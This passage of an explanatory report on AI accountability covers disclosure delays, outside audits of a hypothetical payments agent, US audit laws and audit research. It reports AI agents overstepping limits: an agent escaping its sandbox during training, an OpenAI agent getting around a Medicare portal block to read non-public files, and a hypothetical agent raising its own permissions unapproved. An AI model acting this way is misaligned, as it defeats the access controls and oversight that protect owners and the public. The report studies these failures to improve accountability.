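This rule may have had an early test on 20 September, when, according to the complaint, an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours. If that is true and the alert was among the most severe, OpenAI took about four times as long as its own rule allowed. A company that repairs a control after an incident should therefore test the repair, including whether people act on the alerts.

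### The Medicare portal

Investigating the July attack led OpenAI to search its records for other misbehaviour. It found that one of its agents had got into an Australian government website on 18 June (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The agent had been researching public spending on medicine. When a Medicare statistics portal blocked its access to some information, it found a way around the restriction and read both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

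The records don't suggest that anyone in Australia had noticed the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's inquiry would examine why its own systems had missed it (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, and told the government on 10 September. It took 54 days to discover the breach and another 30 to report it, 84 days in total. Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September but did not mention the breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*.

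The notice was an email to an inbox for security tips from the public. Documents released in parliament show that staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check (Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the government added to it. A company can avoid both delays by agreeing in advance with its suppliers and customers whom to call about an incident.

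Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee on 6 October. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that he apologised and described new safeguards. He also admitted that OpenAI should have told those affected much sooner. When a member asked whether staff had used AI to write the email, Kwon said he didn't think so but would check. Antena 3, citing the Guardian, later reported that staff had used AI for parts of the wording and that people had checked the final version. The detail is minor, but a prepared statement would probably have left it out, which shows the value of a forum where members can ask specific questions.

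The government announced the results of its review on 10 November and accepted all 18 recommendations, but did not publish the findings. It plans a new regulator and a law in 2027 that would require companies to report such incidents. It will also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent a model from doing harm (Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026)). Until then, companies decide whether to notify anyone, as both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

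None of this punishes OpenAI for the June breach. In September, Albanese said the inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face charges (Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026)). But the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That reason is odd, since the government itself was the victim. Albanese has described the privacy effects as minor, which may explain why nobody pursued the matter.

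### What differed

The same developer was responsible in both cases, but events took a very different course:

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Who detected the breach | The victim | OpenAI, in a search of old records |
| From the start of the breach to OpenAI's identifying its agents | 9 days | 54 days |
| From then to notice | 1 day | 30 days |
| Outside inquiry | Three investigators for six days, on OpenAI's terms | A government review with unpublished findings, and a public hearing |
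| Consequences by November | Lawsuits, Senate questions and delays to OpenAI's own work | An apology and plans for new laws |

The most informative difference is in notice. Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI made the connection, so the public was looking for a culprit and another company might have identified it. In the Medicare case, only OpenAI knew about the breach, and it waited a month to give notice. OpenAI was also searching through billions of runs, and the Medicare breach did less damage, which may have contributed to the delay. Still, a victim that keeps good records seems to be in a much stronger position than one that has to wait to be notified.

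Neither outside inquiry was fully independent. OpenAI controlled what METR and Redwood could see. Australia's review was independent of OpenAI, but Services Australia helped carry it out and so helped judge its own failure to notice the breach. The parliamentary hearing was probably the closest either case came to Bovens's forum, because the parliamentarians could question OpenAI in public and had no part in the events. They could not impose a penalty, though their questions and the government's embarrassment may have helped produce the proposed law.

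That law will have to deal with developers' incentive to stay silent. A developer that finds a breach in its own records, and knows nobody else has noticed, gains little by reporting it and may face a lawsuit. The Australian review therefore suggested legal protection for developers that promptly report incidents and near misses. This seems sensible as long as the reporting deadline runs from the day the developer finds the breach and is much shorter than the 30 days OpenAI took.

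## Outside audits and what follows from them

A law that makes companies report breaches depends on them to find the breaches first. An audit lets an outsider look for problems that a company has missed or kept quiet about, ideally before they cause harm.

Different bodies can carry out the different parts of accountability in Bovens's sense, from questioning the company to imposing consequences. An outside auditor can trace a payment back to its controls and their owner but usually can't punish anyone. A board or regulator can act on the findings but may lack the skill to read the logs. If the findings never reach someone who can act on them, the audit only produces information.

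### Auditing the payments agent

Suppose the company hires an outside firm in January to examine the agent's work from October to December, when it made 30,000 transfers.

The auditor and the company first agree on which agent, which period and which question the audit covers, such as whether the controls against wrong payees worked throughout the quarter. The audit should include the sub-agents and the vendor's logs, since the company could otherwise get a clean report by leaving out the parts most likely to fail. The company changed the clerks' screen after October's loss, so the auditor has to judge the old and new versions of the payee match separately.

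The auditor then chooses which controls and actions to examine. The company's matrix already shows which controls matter most or lack a test. The best sample of actions depends on what the auditor is looking for. Suppose clerks wrongly confirmed six false accounts during the quarter, and the agent made one payment to each. A random sample of 60 transfers would have only about a 1% chance of including any of the six. A random sample is much better for checking whether a control ran at all. If the payee match had not run for 5% of transfers, the same sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

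To look for fraud, the auditor should sample changes of bank details instead. If clerks confirmed 300 changes in the quarter, a sample of 60 would have a 74% chance of including at least one of the six false ones. The auditor would still have to recognise it as false, for example by phoning each supplier on a number from an independent source.

Next, the auditor traces each item in both directions. It checks the bank statement against the log, as the company should do every day, and then checks the log against the statement. The second check can reveal logged payments that never happened. The auditor also traces each sampled payment to the person who authorised it, and each control in the matrix to its risk and its latest test.

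Agents can break these trails in new ways. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, describes a hypothetical agent that raises its own permissions for 30 minutes. The change is logged as "Permission temporarily elevated to complete task", with no ticket or human approval behind it. In another example, an agent creates hundreds of identities that disappear before anyone can review them. The payments agent's 50 month-end sub-agents could cause the same problem, so the auditor should sample from a record of every identity the company issued, including those since deleted.

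The auditor reads the company's test results and repeats some of the tests. It plants 50 new false invoices without warning the clerks, and the payee match stops 31. If the match really stopped 80% of false invoices, a result this low would occur in only about one trial in 400. The auditor estimates that the match misses 38% of false invoices, which would cost the company about $15,200 a month.

The audit report lists the exceptions, meaning the places where the auditor found something other than what the company had claimed:

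| Exception | Why it matters | Response required |
|---|---|---|
| The payee match stopped 31 of 50 planted invoices | The finance director accepted an expected loss of $8,000 a month, not $15,200 | The payments manager improves the match within 30 days |
| Nobody has tested the approval of transfers above $2,500 | The company relies on it for two risks | The payments manager runs a trial within 60 days |
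| Three of 20 sampled sub-agents had no recorded owner | Nobody could be asked to explain what they did | The lead engineer blocks sub-agents without an owner |

Finally, the auditor follows up in April by planting new invoices, because a note from the payments manager saying the match is "fixed" would be weak evidence. If the match fails again, someone has to impose a consequence, such as cutting the agent's daily limit until the match passes. The finance director may not be the right person to decide this, since the audit also concerns her decision to accept the risk, so the report should go to the board as well.

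### Who should audit

The company could have chosen a different kind of auditor. Each has some advantages:

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Skill | Power to compel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Usually broad | Low, because the company employs them | Knows the business, but may not know AI | Only through management or the board |
| Outside firm paid by the company | Set by contract or law | Moderate, because it wants to keep the client | Varies | Can refuse to give a clean report |
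| Certification body | Set by the standard | Moderate, for the same reason | Knows the standard well | Can refuse or withdraw the certificate |
| Evaluators inside a laboratory | Potentially the deepest | Depends on who pays them and who controls publication | Potentially high | None, unless the laboratory grants it |
| Public regulator | Set by law | High towards the company, but open to political pressure | Hard to recruit | Can have fines and legal orders |

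An internal team can check the payments agent every week, which an outsider is unlikely to do, but the team's reports are less useful to a supplier or a court, which have no reason to trust the company's staff. A certificate under a standard such as AIUC-1 solves part of this problem, because many customers can rely on one audit. However, the certificate covers only the questions in the standard, and the agent may change the day after the audit.

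Evaluators inside a laboratory could see a model during training and talk to the people who built it. METR and Redwood Research had a brief version of this access during six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. A longer stay would let evaluators find problems nobody had thought to show them, but they might also come to depend on the laboratory's goodwill. It matters a lot whether they can publish without its permission.

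When the stakes are high, it seems best for a regulator to choose skilled private auditors, guarantee their access and act on what they find. None of the recent American laws and commitments quite does this.

### The laws and commitments so far

| Measure | Status | What an auditor may see | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Everything reasonably necessary | The developer publishes a redacted report, and the state can seek a penalty if there was a violation |
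| California SB 813 | Law, with criteria for auditors due by 2028 | Whatever the company agrees to | Nothing automatic, but the audit can be evidence in a lawsuit |
| California AB 1405 | Law, with a registry of auditors due by 2029 | No general right of access | It mainly penalises misconduct by auditors |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed on 29 September 2026 | Left to the companies and their auditors | A board committee ensures that the company fixes the problem |
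| Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary, made in September 2026 | Depends on the terms with each evaluator | Depends on the same terms |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires audits of developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require independent audits of such developers.

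Each year, an auditor must check whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's safety rules and assess the developer's internal controls. One rule requires the developer to follow its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must also cover models that the developer uses only internally.

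The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require that they be read on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and even note-taking. These restrictions protect trade secrets, though it would be hard to check thousands of log entries without taking notes.

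The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A bad report carries no penalty in itself, but the attorney general can sue a developer that broke its own framework or skipped the audit, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest developer covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity may be the greater deterrent. The Act gives victims no right to sue.

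Under California's SB 813, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing them, for example over conflicts of interest. The office of Senator McNerney, who sponsored the law, describes the framework as voluntary, and no company has to hire one of these organizations.

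If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is relevant to the case but does not settle it. This gives careful companies a reason to be audited, but careless ones have a reason to avoid an audit because it might produce evidence against them.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will bar unregistered auditors from selling or conducting audits of compliance with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), people will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor, who could then lose the registration and be referred to the attorney general. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are participating in the audit. It also prohibits relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair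 independence, but an auditor who hopes to be hired by the company after the audit still has a reason to be lenient.

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, a one-page document that the president described as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company commits to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

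The accord leaves much about outside audits to the companies. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. None of its four commitments requires a company to publish audit findings. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors, though her firm sells AI assessments and could benefit from stricter rules about who may provide them. The accord does say that it may make sense to turn its commitments into law as the technology develops.

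In his 12 September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. These pledges could give outsiders more access than the Illinois law does, but they are voluntary, so evaluators would have no legal right to stay if they found something embarrassing.

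### Whether audits reward paperwork

Critics worry that audits encourage companies to produce documents instead of making their systems safer. An auditor can easily confirm that a policy exists, so a company that wants a clean report will make sure it has one. The Illinois law may add to this problem because it partly measures developers against frameworks they write themselves. A promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" is easier to keep than a promise to stop a training run within 30 minutes. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) is more optimistic and describes the law as a move towards making developers demonstrate that their processes work. How far the law does this will depend on whether auditors test controls or only read documents describing them.

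New York City has already tried mandatory audits of AI. Since July 2023, it has enforced Local Law 144, under which employers that use certain hiring algorithms need an independent bias audit every year and must publish a summary. The audit compares how often the algorithm selects people from different groups:

Impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

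If an algorithm selects 40% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold for possible discrimination. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a poor result can comply just by publishing it.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only algorithms that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers largely judge that for themselves. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, but employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

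In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement of the law. The responsible city department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The law therefore seems to have failed largely because employers could opt out and hardly anyone checked compliance, so its failure doesn't show that audits are useless.

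Audits have changed behaviour in other fields. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers recheck some readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the plants they audited reduced pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it is hard to tell which mattered most.

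The prospect of an audit can also deter misconduct. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. Olken raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% for some of the villages. Engineers then dug up samples of the finished roads to estimate their actual cost. The share of spending that had gone missing was eight percentage points lower in the villages that expected an audit.

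There is some similar evidence for AI. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested face-analysis software from three companies that an earlier public audit had criticised for misclassifying darker-skinned women. The companies' error rates for this group had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had not covered had error rates of 22.5% and 31.4% for the same group. The audit was not a randomised experiment, so the companies might have improved anyway. The auditors could test the products from outside and publish their findings without permission, which outsiders cannot do with an agent that works inside a company's payment system.

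There appears to be no comparable study of audits of AI agents. The recent outside reviews of DeepMind's safety case and OpenAI's agents found weaknesses, but they were not designed to measure whether outside review makes developers safer. The experiments elsewhere suggest the Illinois law would be stronger if someone other than the developer chose the auditor and the state rechecked some of the auditor's work.

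Even a good annual audit may find a fault too late. Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the fact becomes ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous AI, partly because an agent's behaviour can drift while it is in use. If a fault caused ten extra wrong transfers a month and began just after one audit, the payments company could lose $480,000 before the next. The auditor could find such a fault sooner by planting a few false invoices every week, at times the company cannot predict.
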